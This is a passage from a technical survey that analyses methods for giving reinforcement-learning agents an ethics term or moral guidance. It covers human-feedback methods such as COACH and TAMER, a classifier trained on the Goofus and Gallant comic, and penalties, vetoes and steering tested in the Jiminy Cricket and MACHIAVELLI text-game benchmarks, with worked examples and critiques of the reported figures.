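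MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than the agent's present behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the return expected from state s if the agent carries on as usual. For example, suppose a nurse considers the quiet corridor worth 14 points overall, squeezing past the patient slowly worth 10 and pushing past worth 4. The feedback would then be:

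| What the robot usually does | Feedback for pushing past | Feedback for squeezing past | Feedback for the quiet corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes past | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Squeezes past | −6 | 0 | +4 |
| Takes the quiet corridor | −10 | −4 | 0 |

The nurse's opinion of the three actions never changes, but the feedback for squeezing past goes from +6 to −4, and the praise for taking the quiet corridor disappears once the robot has learned to take it. If the robot treated these numbers as fixed rewards, its ethics term would depend on when the nurse was watching.

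COACH, the learning method that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, uses feedback to adjust the policy directly. The policy depends on a set of numbers θ, and after feedback f the agent changes them by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability of the action it took, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest. Praise makes the action more likely, disapproval makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing. Dividing by π(s, a) stops common actions from dominating just because the agent takes them more often. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the method converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

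People's feedback doesn't match the advantage exactly. A dog that always takes the detour should get 0 for taking it again, but participants gave −18.3. In the 2019 dog experiments, people also kept giving praise after a week of perfect performance. The convergence result allows for some of this mismatch, because it still holds if the trainer is equally harsh or generous towards every action in a given state.

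MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned three of them. The other two required the trainer to build up a behaviour from parts, and TAMER tended to forget one part while learning the next. The trainer was one of the co-authors, so the test doesn't show how COACH would work for a non-expert, such as a nurse.

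They also devised a case in which praise made TAMER unlearn a behaviour. They used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. Suppose the predicted approval was 5 for staying and 3.5 for driving forward. A single reward of 1 is lower than the prediction for staying, so if that prediction moves halfway towards the reward, it falls to 3 and driving forward now has the higher predicted approval. With COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

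Deep COACH, a later version of COACH, uses a neural network to learn from raw images. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) compared it with COACH and a neural-network version of TAMER in the video game Minecraft, again on ordinary tasks.

### What silence means

Trainers often give less feedback as an agent improves. Most of Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further. If the agent treats missing feedback as a reward of zero, it may unlearn what they taught it.

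Suppose that staff give the delivery robot 3 points each time it completes the quiet route. That route is then worth 14 + 3 = 17, against 16 for the short one, and the robot learns to take it. The staff are satisfied and stop commenting. After every trip, the robot moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the return it received, which is now only 14. After four silent trips the estimate is

14 + 3 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 15.97

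On the next trip the robot goes back to pushing past the patient. If both routes had taken 4 steps, the estimate for the quiet route would have fallen towards 16 but never below it, and the robot would have kept taking that route. Silence therefore does the most damage where ethical behaviour reduces task reward, which is also where the robot most needs an ethics term.

Habits that people teach through disapproval last longer. If staff deduct 3 points for pushing past the patient, the short route is worth 13 and the robot avoids it. After staff stop watching, the robot still needs four unpunished trips to raise its estimate of that route above 14, but it now makes those trips only when it is exploring. If it explores the short route on one trip in 20, the habit lasts about 80 trips.

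Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, point out that people don't usually drop a behaviour as soon as the praise ends. For example, a student named Allen writes short, clear sentences because his mentor praises them. He continues after he graduates, when the mentor no longer reads his work, because he now finds such sentences satisfying. A learner that only maximised praise would have no reason to continue.

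TAMER leaves its predictions unchanged when the trainer gives no feedback, because the trainer may be distracted or absent. An ethics term could use the same rule. The robot would keep a separate prediction of approval, change it only when somebody comments, and add it to the task reward on every trip. The quiet route would then stay at 17 as long as nobody objected. But staff could no longer weaken a habit by withholding praise, so if the robot found a reward cycle, they would have to punish it explicitly.

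Ignoring silence can also waste information. MacGlashan and colleagues describe SABL, a method by Loftin and colleagues that can learn how often a particular trainer gives explicit praise or punishment. For example, suppose a nurse praises 20 per cent of considerate trips and scolds the robot for 90 per cent of inconsiderate ones. Silence then follows 80 per cent of considerate trips and 10 per cent of inconsiderate ones. If the robot starts out undecided about whether a certain route is considerate, one silent response raises the probability to

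0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.89

If a colleague praises 90 per cent of considerate trips and scolds after only 20 per cent of inconsiderate ones, silence lowers the probability that a trip was considerate from 0.5 to 0.11. Ho's *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback* uses a simpler model in which silence is equally likely after right and wrong actions, so silence leaves the probability at 0.5.

These calculations assume that the nurse saw the trip. If the first nurse is out of the room half the time, silence follows 90 per cent of considerate trips and 55 per cent of inconsiderate ones, and the probability rises only to 0.62. After the nurse has gone home, silence gives no information about the trip. A robot that kept using the original model would treat every unseen push as probably acceptable, and would grow more confident with each one. The robot needs to know whether somebody was watching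 before it draws any conclusion from silence.

### From teaching tasks to teaching morals

In most of these experiments, people trained agents to do tasks with no moral content, such as reaching a house, playing Tetris, climbing a hill or following a ball. The closest the experiments came to teaching a moral rule was keeping a dog out of a garden or a child off a carpet, and nobody had to judge a serious harm or a conflict between two people's interests.

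The calculations about reward cycles and fading praise apply whatever the feedback is about, but people may not give moral feedback in the same way. They may rarely praise ordinary decency, because they expect it, and they may keep condemning a serious wrong long after they would have tired of correcting a dog that was slow to learn. Some evidence suggests that people also use moral punishment to communicate. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the wrongdoer showed that they had understood the message. But those people were punishing another person for a past offence, not training a machine.

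A designer could apply these findings by adapting Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's ethics term, using feedback to estimate the probability that staff consider an action wrong. Praise would lower this probability but add no reward, so it could not create a reward cycle. A lack of feedback when nobody was in the room would leave the estimate unchanged. The robot would still have to recognise when staff were praising only an improvement, or it would learn that squeezing past patients is acceptable. None of these experiments tested an ethics term of this kind.

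## A children's comic as moral teacher: the Goofus and Gallant agents

A classifier trained on labelled examples can score every action a delivery robot takes, including those that nurses aren't there to see. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to train an agent with such a classifier. The labels came from *Goofus and Gallant*, an American comic strip that has taught young children manners since 1940.

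### Labels from a comic strip

Each strip shows Goofus behaving badly and Gallant behaving well in similar situations, so a sentence about either boy already has a moral label. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, collected 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns so that a classifier could not simply learn the names. They trained several classifiers on half of the sentences and tested them on the other half. The best was based on BERT, a language model that represents each word according to its context. It was right 90.8 per cent of the time, compared with 61.4 per cent before it was trained on the comic.

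The labels reflect what the magazine's editors want to teach, so they avoid a weakness of Wu and Lin's tally, which treats common behaviour as right. Even if most children leave their toys on the floor, the comic still shows Goofus as wrong to do it. The comic also supplies plenty of bad behaviour, which demonstrations by decent people lack. Georgia Tech describes an earlier system, Quixote, that rewarded an agent for acting like a story's protagonist. The comic was cheaper to use because researchers had to crowdsource Quixote's stories.

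Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, tested whether a classifier could do well on the comic from cheerful and gloomy words alone. A ready-made model that classifies text as positive or negative in tone labelled only 62 per cent of the sentences correctly, while a newly trained BERT classifier reached 94 per cent.

A classifier that is accurate on the comic may not be accurate on other text, so the 2020 paper also tested it on plot events from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook for writers, and on plot summaries of science fiction films and series. The 2021 paper reports accuracies of 83 and 85 per cent on these two collections without further training, but the best such figures in the 2020 paper are 74.1 and 73.1 per cent. Accuracy reached 83.8 and 87.4 per cent only after the classifiers had also trained on labelled sentences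 from the new collections.

Even the 74.1 per cent accuracy on *Plotto* is no better than a program could achieve by always giving the same label, because the published precision and recall figures imply that about 74 per cent of the sentences had that label. The classifier did transfer some of what it learned, since it found just over half of the sentences with the rarer label. But the test sentences were also the easier cases, because five people labelled each one and the researchers discarded *Plotto* sentences on which more than one person dissented and science fiction sentences on which anyone did. The agents in the 2021 paper used the classifier without further training, in games about bank robberies and post offices.

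### What multiplication can and cannot reward

For each sentence, the classifier produces two raw scores, which can be any positive or negative number. Let N be the score for "normative", meaning in keeping with social norms, and U the score for "non-normative". Al Nahian and colleagues built three agents that use these scores:

- GG-pos learns from task reward × N.
- GG-mix learns from task reward × (N − U).
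- GG-shaped learns from the task reward alone. Before it acts, it multiplies its own preference for each available action by N − U, then converts the results into probabilities.

The first two agents multiply the task reward, whereas the ethics terms in earlier sections added to it. Suppose a post office clerk earns 1 point for stamping a form and nothing for helping a customer. If helping has a normative score of 3, GG-pos receives 0 × 3 = 0 for it, and would still receive 0 however high the score. With addition, the clerk would receive 3 points multiplied by some weight, and a large enough weight would make helping worth stamping one fewer form.

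Multiplication does have an advantage here. If task rewards are never negative, a loop of actions that earned nothing before the multiplication still earns nothing after it, so the clerk can't collect points by helping the same customer over and over.

But wrong actions that earn no task reward also go unpunished. If the delivery robot received points only at the door, it would earn 0 × −3 = 0 for pushing past the patient and still collect the full delivery reward. A penalty of 1 point per step would make the result worse. Under GG-mix, the robot would then earn −1 × −3 = 3 points for a shove with N − U = −3 and lose 3 points for a considerate step with N − U = 3. This problem does not seem to have arisen in the three games, since Al Nahian and colleagues describe only rewards for making progress.

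A later method also multiplies the task reward but deals with both faults. Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, give the agent a reputation between 0 and 1. It falls as soon as the agent breaks a norm and recovers gradually while the agent complies, so a wrong action reduces the rewards that come afterwards. The agent receives

task reward × reputation, if the task reward is positive

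task reward × (2 − reputation), if it is negative

A bad reputation therefore shrinks gains and enlarges losses. In one example, reaching a goal earns 100 points, every other step costs 1, and a social norm forbids walking on the lawn. Varys and colleagues calculated the discounted return of three routes for different recovery times:

| Steps to regain a full reputation | Worst offender | Lesser offender | Keeps off the lawn |
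|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

The best policy changes twice as the recovery time grows. With a short recovery time, an agent can break the norm early and still arrive with its reputation restored, so the designer has to match the recovery time to the length of the task. Under this method, an agent never earns more than the original task reward by being kind. Helping can still be the better choice if the norms treat walking past someone in need as a violation, because it then protects later rewards.

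GG-shaped has a different problem with signs, because its preferences are raw numbers that can be negative. If it has a preference of −1 for both helping and hitting someone, and N − U is 2 for helping and −2 for hitting, multiplying them gives new preferences of −2 and 2, which make hitting e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely as helping. Griffith and colleagues' policy shaping avoids this because it multiplies probabilities, which are never negative. Training may partly compensate, since the network can learn different preferences, but Al Nahian and colleagues do not discuss this.

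### The superhero, the clerk and the team player

Al Nahian and colleagues tested the agents in three small text games, in which an agent chooses from a list of commands such as "go west". They compared these agents with a baseline agent that used the same learning algorithm but only the task reward. Each result is an average over five runs.

In Superhero World, the agent must find out about a bank robbery and then stop it. It can beat an informant and shoot the robbers, or take a longer path in which it does the informant a favour and persuades the robbers to surrender. All the agents learned to earn the maximum task reward. The baseline agent favoured the violent path, while GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful one. GG-shaped chose peaceful actions more than half the time, but not consistently.

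Multiplying the task reward by the classifier's score suits this game because both paths lead to the same task rewards. The scores can make the reward for getting information larger when the agent asks for it than when it beats someone to get it. The difference in return between the paths is also small, since the peaceful path earns the same rewards a little later.

Clerk World has a larger conflict. Ten forms lie around a post office, and the agent earns a small reward for each one it stamps and a larger one for finishing the job. It can also aid or question a customer or a colleague, but each time it does, one form chosen at random stops earning a reward. GG-pos and GG-mix learned to take almost no altruistic actions. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the normative reward added to the task signal was too small to make up for the lost forms. But their published formulas don't add a normative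 reward to the task signal. If the code follows those formulas, helping earns zero however highly the classifier scores it, so a larger normative score would not have changed the result.

GG-shaped took many more of the actions that the researchers counted as normative, and its task score was about 40 per cent of the best they observed. They attribute the lost points to altruism. This is plausible, because helping leaves the clerk with fewer forms, but their way of counting makes it hard to tell how much of the loss came from helping. They counted an action as normative if it was not needed for the shortest solution and did not make the main task fail. Taken literally, this includes waiting and looking around. The classifier also gave low scores to moving in any compass direction, and a clerk that moves less will find fewer forms. According to the caption of one of their graphs, the fall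 in task reward late in training did not come from an increase in normative actions.

The same definition makes the Playground World results harder to interpret. There, the agent is a child who must put on sports gear, attend a team meeting and go out to play. It can also help or interrupt teammates, but neither is required and neither reduces the task reward. All the agents earned the maximum task reward, and about 40 per cent of the actions that GG-pos and GG-shaped took were "normative". The baseline agent learned that such actions were unnecessary. But GG-pos gets no reward for optional help, so its formula doesn't explain why it would choose to help. By the stated definition, annoying a teammate would also count towards the 40 per cent.

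Al Nahian and colleagues conclude that re-ranking handles difficult trade-offs better than changing the reward. The Superhero World results suggest the opposite, and Clerk World compares re-ranking only with reward formulas that cannot reward altruistic acts. They did not test an agent that learns from task reward + weight × normative score. Their introduction lists summing rewards among the techniques that re-ranking outperforms, but none of their three formulas is a sum. In later work, Ammanabrolu (2022) used a language model's social knowledge to restrict the actions of an agent called GALAD in larger text games.

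### The same action in different words

The classifier judges sentences, so each action needed a written description. To keep their own expectations out of the descriptions, Al Nahian and colleagues had 50 crowdworkers write them. The workers saw the setting, the agent's role and the command, then wrote a sentence about someone carrying it out. For a shopper told to eat a carrot, the sample answer was that he ate it but it was gross. Each action had three descriptions, and the program picked one at random every time the agent acted.

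In a separate experiment, the researchers trained GG-mix with one set of wordings at a time, keeping the game, the task reward and the classifier the same. In Superhero World, the agent strongly preferred peaceful actions with two of the sets. With the third, it mixed peaceful and violent actions, because the classifier gave some of the descriptions the opposite label from the researchers'.

The paper also lists the classifier's average scores for 36 actions, rescaled from the raw scores that the agents used. Some of them are hard to reconcile with anyone's morals:

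| Action | Normative | Non-normative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 | 0.163 |
| Take money | 0.360 | 0.205 | 0.155 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 | 0.127 |
| Pay attention | 0.331 | 0.208 | 0.123 |
| Give money | 0.325 | 0.244 | 0.081 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | 0.035 |
| Prompt surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 | 0.015 |
| Beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | −0.024 |
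| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 |

Annoying teammates scores as normative, by a slightly wider margin than paying attention in the meeting. Only five of the 36 actions score higher as non-normative than as normative: beating the informant and going north, south, east or west. Going south scores worse than beating the informant. Al Nahian and colleagues note that the crowdworkers often left loaded words out of their descriptions of violent actions such as shooting, but used some for ambiguous actions such as going, waiting and looking.

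Mixing the wordings at random helps an agent that learns from the reward. Suppose a peaceful action that earns 1 point has N − U = 2 under two of its wordings and −1 under the third. GG-mix receives 2, 2 or −1 points for the same action, and over many episodes it learns the average, 1. An agent that always saw the third wording would learn to avoid the action. Re-ranking benefits less from averaging because it applies whichever wording comes up to the current choice, so the bad wording would work against the peaceful action about a third of the time. This fits the inconsistency of GG-shaped in Superhero World, which Al Nahian and colleagues also attribute to misclassified wordings.

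Averaging can't correct the classifier's errors when most descriptions of an action bias it in the same direction. This would happen if the software that described the delivery robot's trips usually left out the patient.

Some sentences are hard to label even when they are complete. The 2025 paper gives the example of a boy who tells his father he thinks he broke the camera and apologizes. Breaking the camera was wrong and admitting it was right, but the classifier has to give the sentence a single label. It also processes each sentence on its own, so it misses relevant earlier events.

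### Whose manners the agents learn

*Goofus and Gallant* reflects the norms of the American adults who write it. Al Nahian and colleagues say that their classifier reflects Western norms, which they do not regard as universal. They say other societies could train the same kind of classifier on their own material, but acknowledge that suitable labelled collections are uncommon. Anyone who swapped the labels could also use the method to train an agent to misbehave.

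American norms have also changed during the comic's run. Julie Beck read strips from several decades for a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, which Bunk excerpts, and found that adults' expectations of children had shifted. Gallant held back his tears in the 1950s but has expressed his feelings more openly since 2000. The researchers left out strips from before 1995 because of these changes. For a similar reason, they removed overtly racist and misogynistic plot events from *Plotto* before testing the classifier.

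Even within one society, people don't always agree with the comic. When 20 people labelled its sentences for the 2020 paper, they matched the official labels 81.8 per cent of the time, less often than the classifier did. This doesn't show that the classifier is a better moral judge, because it was trained on the comic's own labels. The survey also asked people to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in context, which is a different question from whether it is wrong.

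For the 2025 paper, crowdworkers chose which principles each of 400 scenes upheld or violated. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers found that people understood the principles differently and that one action could involve several. People who agree that Goofus was wrong may therefore disagree about why, and the reason affects how the lesson should apply to a new case. If Goofus runs down a hospital corridor, the lesson might be about safety, noise or obedience. A delivery robot that moves silently would break only some of those norms.

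The comic's lessons are also about childhood matters: chores, sharing and politeness. Its two labels don't separate rudeness from serious harm. A high non-normative score means that a sentence closely resembles those about Goofus, not that the action does a lot of damage. An agent that uses the score to set the size of a reward could so treat clearly described bad manners as worse than vaguely described violence. Al Nahian and colleagues warn against using their models in real settings.

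## Penalties and vetoes in text games: Jiminy Cricket and MACHIAVELLI

Al Nahian and colleagues multiplied the task reward by moral scores or re-ranked the agent's choices, but they did not test the plain sum of a task reward and an ethics term. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) tested that sum in much larger games. They used one moral classifier both to deduct points from the reward and to block actions before the agent took them. Blocking is a form of policy shaping, which Bahrpeyma classes as guidance given alongside the reward rather than added to it.

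### What the games pay for

Jiminy Cricket, named after Pinocchio's conscience, is a collection of 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. The player types commands, reads what happens and earns points for solving puzzles. The games have 1,838 locations in total, compared with 12 in Al Nahian and colleagues' three games.

A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelling every event that mattered morally. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft a 2 and trespassing a 1. An act counts as bad if any aspect of it is bad, even if the circumstances might justify it.

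The games' points are a poor guide to morals. The player earns points for gruesomely killing a lizard in one scene but gets nothing for helping an old man in another. Experts wrote a full-score walkthrough for each game, and 17.2 per cent of the rewarded actions in these walkthroughs were immoral. The walkthroughs contain few unnecessary immoral acts, so a player probably can't get the full score without doing something immoral.

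The labels are consistent but open to dispute. Two annotators who independently labelled 42 scenarios agreed on the broad category every time and on the exact degree 95 per cent of the time. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed crowdworkers 210 of the labelled events, each with the 15 turns before it. The workers considered 81 per cent of the events morally relevant. They agreed with the label on whether an event was good or bad 67 per cent of the time, and with the whole label only 24 per cent of the time. The annotators had followed a shared set of examples and ignored earlier events, while the workers judged each act in context. An agent with a perfect score in Jiminy Cricket therefore follows the annotators' rules, which many people would apply differently.

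### A fine or a veto

In these experiments, the language model GPT-2 generates commands that suit the scene, and a second network estimates a Q-value for each. The agent picks a command with probability proportional to e^Q, so it usually takes the one with the highest Q-value but sometimes takes others.

The moral classifier is RoBERTa, another language model, which Hendrycks and colleagues had trained on everyday moral judgements. Its input is each command written as a short sentence, such as "I take purse", and its output is a score f for how immoral the action is. The sentence doesn't specify whose purse it is. The classifier was right 63.4 per cent of the time on a hard test set of moral questions. In the games, it gave a randomly chosen immoral action a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

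An action is flagged if its score is above 0.39. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this threshold so that the classifier would flag 10 per cent of harmless actions. The ethics term then deducts a fixed amount from the reward:

new reward = task reward − 0.5, if f > 0.39

The alternative leaves the reward alone and lowers the Q-value that the agent uses to choose:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10, if f > 0.39

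A deduction of 10 is usually large enough to work as a veto. But if every action GPT-2 generates is flagged, they all lose 10, their ranking stays the same, and the agent still takes one of them.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried both methods with the annotators' labels in place of the classifier. They trained each agent from five starting points in every game, with at most 100 actions per episode. The immorality score is the sum of the degrees of all bad acts towards others in an episode.

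| Method | Who identifies immoral actions | Immorality | Game completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | Nobody | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Penalty in the reward | Classifier | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| Veto | Classifier | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Penalty in the reward | Annotators | 1.26 | 3.64 |
| Veto | Annotators | 0.13 | 3.52 |

With the classifier, the veto reduced immorality by 39 per cent overall and lowered it in 22 of the 25 games. The paper's text gives 64 per cent and 23 games, but its tables don't match those figures. The 64 per cent figure seems to come from dividing the reduction by the lower score instead of the higher one.

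Starcross and Moonmist account for about half of the total fall. In the other 23 games, the average fell by about 26 per cent. Neither the unshaped agent nor the agent with the veto made any progress in Starcross, so we can't use the improvement there to judge whether an agent can behave well and still earn points.

Better moral judgement made more difference than the choice between penalty and veto. With the classifier, switching from the penalty to the veto lowered immorality by 0.25. Replacing the classifier with the annotators' labels lowered it by 0.89 for the penalty and by 1.77 for the veto.

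Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the veto improves behaviour without sacrificing performance. But none of these agents completed more than 4 per cent of the remaining game on average, and an agent with random Q-values completed 0.88 per cent. The expert walkthroughs finished every game, with an average immorality score of 14.12. A more capable agent would presumably reach more situations where points depend on an immoral act, and a veto would prevent it from earning those points.

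### Whether the comparison was fair

The veto beat the penalty in 18 of the 25 games, but it deducted 10, while the penalty deducted only 0.5. Suppose the agent is choosing between stealing a purse and leaving it, and neither affects the game score. Once the agent has learned the penalty, it values leaving the purse 0.5 more than stealing it. The odds in favour of leaving it are then e^0.5 ≈ 1.6 to 1, so the agent still steals 38 per cent of the time. With the veto, the odds are e^10, or about 22,000 to 1.

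If the purse is worth 5 points, stealing it is still 4.5 points ahead after the penalty but 5 points behind after the veto. As with the delivery robot, a penalty smaller than the return gap can't change which policy is best. The penalty may therefore have scored 1.26 with the annotators' labels only because 0.5 was too small. Hendrycks and colleagues report one deduction size for each method, so their results can't separate the effect of where the deduction is made from that of its size.

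Griffith and colleagues made a closer comparison in 2013, although they measured game scores, not morals. In their small Pac-Man game, they converted a simulated judge's feedback into 100 points, whether they added it to the reward or used it only to influence the choice of action. With constant, correct feedback, the reward method scored 0.54 and the choice method 0.58, on a scale where an unaided agent scores 0. When the judge commented half the time and was right 80 per cent of the time, the reward method scored 0.17, with a wide margin of error, and the choice method 0.25. The choice method still scored higher, but the gap was much smaller than the tenfold difference between 1.26 and 0.13.

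A veto can prevent even the first immoral act, which no penalty can do, however large. Throughout training, the agent with the veto committed immoral acts at a lower rate than the unshaped agent.

The penalty has a different advantage, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out. It comes after the action, so it can take the consequences into account. The command "I open valve" could fill a bath or flood a hospital ward, and a veto has to be decided before the outcome is known. The reward method could not have gained much from this advantage when it used the classifier, which scored only the wording of the command. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with a veto for actions that are plainly wrong and a penalty for harm that only the outcome reveals.

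### Why a threshold helped

The classifier's score is a number between 0 and 1, so a designer could also make the deduction proportional to it:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10 × f

The proportional version did worse than the threshold, with a higher immorality score (2.42 against 1.90) and less of the game completed (3.08 per cent against 3.64). It nonetheless seems more sensible than treating an action that scores 0.40 as certainly immoral and one that scores 0.38 as not immoral at all.

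Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the scores. Here is an invented example of how that could happen:

| Action | Value in the game | Score f | Value after proportional deduction | Value after threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go north | 0 | 0.05 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Read letter | 2 | 0.30 | −1.0 | 2 |
| Take purse | 5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | −5 |

Going north and reading the letter are both harmless, and their scores differ only because of the wording. The proportional deduction makes reading the letter the worst option, even though the letter contains a useful clue. It also leaves theft as the best option because the classifier is unsure about it. The threshold removes the small deductions from harmless actions and applies the full deduction to doubtful ones.

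Noise may not be the whole explanation. Because no score exceeds 1, the proportional deduction for an action above the threshold is almost always smaller than the fixed one. A proportional deduction of 20 × f might have prevented more immoral acts, but it would also have further distorted the choice between harmless ones.

Setting the threshold also takes labelled examples from the agent's environment, which a designer may not have. To find the value that flags 10 per cent of harmless actions, Hendrycks and colleagues used the annotators' labels for commands that GPT-2 suggested along the expert walkthroughs. Without such labels, a designer would have to guess the threshold.

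Every action that passes the threshold receives the same deduction, whether it is trespassing or murder. In the immorality score, three trespasses count as much as one murder. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the classifier with one trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is, total immorality rose to 2.44, but the score for acts of the gravest degree fell from 0.054 to 0.040. Someone who cares mainly about preventing killings might therefore prefer the second classifier despite its worse total.

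### Changing the suggestions instead

Ammanabrolu and colleagues repeated the comparison with their GALAD agent. They intervened earlier, by training the language model that suggests commands to suggest fewer harmful ones, rather than changing the reward or blocking choices.

They started with transcripts of people and programs playing other text games. Delphi, a large model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements, estimated the probability that each action in the transcripts was bad in its context. The suggestion model then learned from each example with a weight proportional to

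1 − P(bad)

An action that Delphi rates as 90 per cent likely to be bad thus has a tenth of the influence of one that is certainly acceptable. Delphi is about 100 times the size of the suggestion model and would be too slow to run at every step of training, but this method runs it only once, before training.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues then added either a reward penalty or a veto to GALAD, using a smaller version of Delphi. They ignored the severity of each offence when scoring harm because people disagreed so much about severity, so these figures are not comparable with those in the earlier table.

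| Agent | Harm | Game completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues' veto | 1.48 | 3.39 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76 |
| GALAD with a veto | 1.33 | 3.54 |
| GALAD with a reward penalty | 1.53 | 2.45 |

The veto again did better than the reward penalty, but neither improved on GALAD alone. Ammanabrolu and colleagues argue that penalties and vetoes force the agent to solve two conflicting problems at once and add noise to its training. The comparison between veto and penalty is again flawed, because the penalty was proportional to the model's score, while the veto used a threshold, following Hendrycks and colleagues' design. The penalty may have suffered from the same small, arbitrary deductions that made the proportional version worse in the earlier experiment.

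Another of their results shows how much a veto depends on the available suggestions. When they gave Hendrycks and colleagues' agent a suggestion model trained on more transcripts, without filtering out bad actions, it completed slightly more of the games, but harm rose from 1.48 to 2.16. The moral classifier and the veto were unchanged. Harm may have risen because the new model suggested more wrong actions that the classifier failed to flag.

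### MACHIAVELLI and its artificial conscience

In 2023 Pan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player chooses from a list of actions instead of typing commands, so the agent doesn't need a model to suggest commands. In one scene, the player can snap a wounded, terrified man's neck, or take his water and supplies and leave him alive.

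The labels cover 13 kinds of ethical violation, including deception, theft and killing. They also measure how much power the player gains and how often the player's actions reduce other characters' well-being. Researchers usually express violations as a percentage of the number committed by an agent that acts at random, so the random agent scores 100.

Pan and colleagues also trained an agent with an "artificial conscience". A language model predicts how immoral, power-seeking and harmful to others' well-being each action is. During training, each prediction that passes a threshold lowers the agent's Q-value for that action by a set amount. This is the Jiminy Cricket veto with three classifications instead of one. The reward still comes only from the game, so the artificial conscience is a form of policy shaping rather than an ethics term added to the reward.

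### Steering an agent after training

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, wanted to avoid training a new agent each time someone's ethical priorities changed. They train an agent on game points alone and change its choices only when it is used. For this they trained a separate classifier for each kind of violation, on games other than those in the test. The probability of choosing action a becomes

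π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

P_agent comes from the agent's Q-values, and P_classifier is higher for actions that the classifier rates as less likely to be violations. The weight α runs from 0 to 1. With α at 0.5, this is the same as tossing a coin before every move to decide whether to sample the action from P_agent or P_classifier.

This is a much weaker restraint than a veto. Suppose the agent would kill the wounded man with a probability of 0.9, and the classifier gives that option a probability of only 0.02. At half weight the agent kills him with a probability of

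0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.46

Griffith and colleagues' original version of policy shaping multiplies the two probabilities instead of averaging them, which would give about 0.16. Subtracting 10 from the Q-value would reduce the probability to about 0.0004.

The classifiers also raise many false alarms because violations are rare, even though their average accuracy is 89 per cent and they catch about 90 per cent of violations. The published scores imply that only about one in nine actions flagged as killing is really a killing. For unfair treatment, the figure is about one in 75. Mujtaba and colleagues accept this because they consider a missed violation worse than a false alarm, but a false alarm can steer the agent away from a harmless action that it needs in order to progress. Better detectors now exist. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports that asking a newer model how bad each option is ranks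 MACHIAVELLI's options with a score of 84 to 92 per cent, compared with 72.5 per cent for Jiminy Cricket's classifier on the same measure. Flaws in the labels and a bias towards options in certain positions limit how much higher the score can go.

### Fewer violations than the plain agent, but not than random play

Mujtaba and colleagues tested their method on ten games, chosen because they contain many kinds of violation. Points are a percentage of the maximum.

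| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 29.67 | 162 |
| Artificial conscience | 27.65 | 106 |
| Steered at half weight | 15.6 | 100 |
| Steered at full weight | 11.9 | 95 |
| Random play | 11.98 | 100 |

Mujtaba and colleagues call their method "comparable" to the artificial conscience in their results, but in their conclusion they claim that it produces more ethical behaviour than agents trained with policy shaping. The table supports this claim only if points are ignored. At half weight, the steered agent has about 6 fewer violations than the agent with the artificial conscience, but it earns 12 fewer points. Choosing actions at random would also reduce violations to 100, without training or classifiers.

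The plain agent scores 17.7 points more than random play and commits 62 more violations. The artificial conscience keeps 89 per cent of the extra points and removes 56 of the extra violations. Steering at half weight removes all 62 but keeps only a fifth of the extra points.

Further results in the paper's appendix suggest that most of the reduction in violations doesn't come from the moral content of the classifiers. Mujtaba and colleagues also steered the plain agent in the opposite direction, towards violations:

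| Weight α | Points, steered away from violations | Violations | Points, steered towards violations | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 19.3 | 108 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 102 | 17.1 | 109 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 | 99 | 15.6 | 110 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 96 | 14.4 | 110 |

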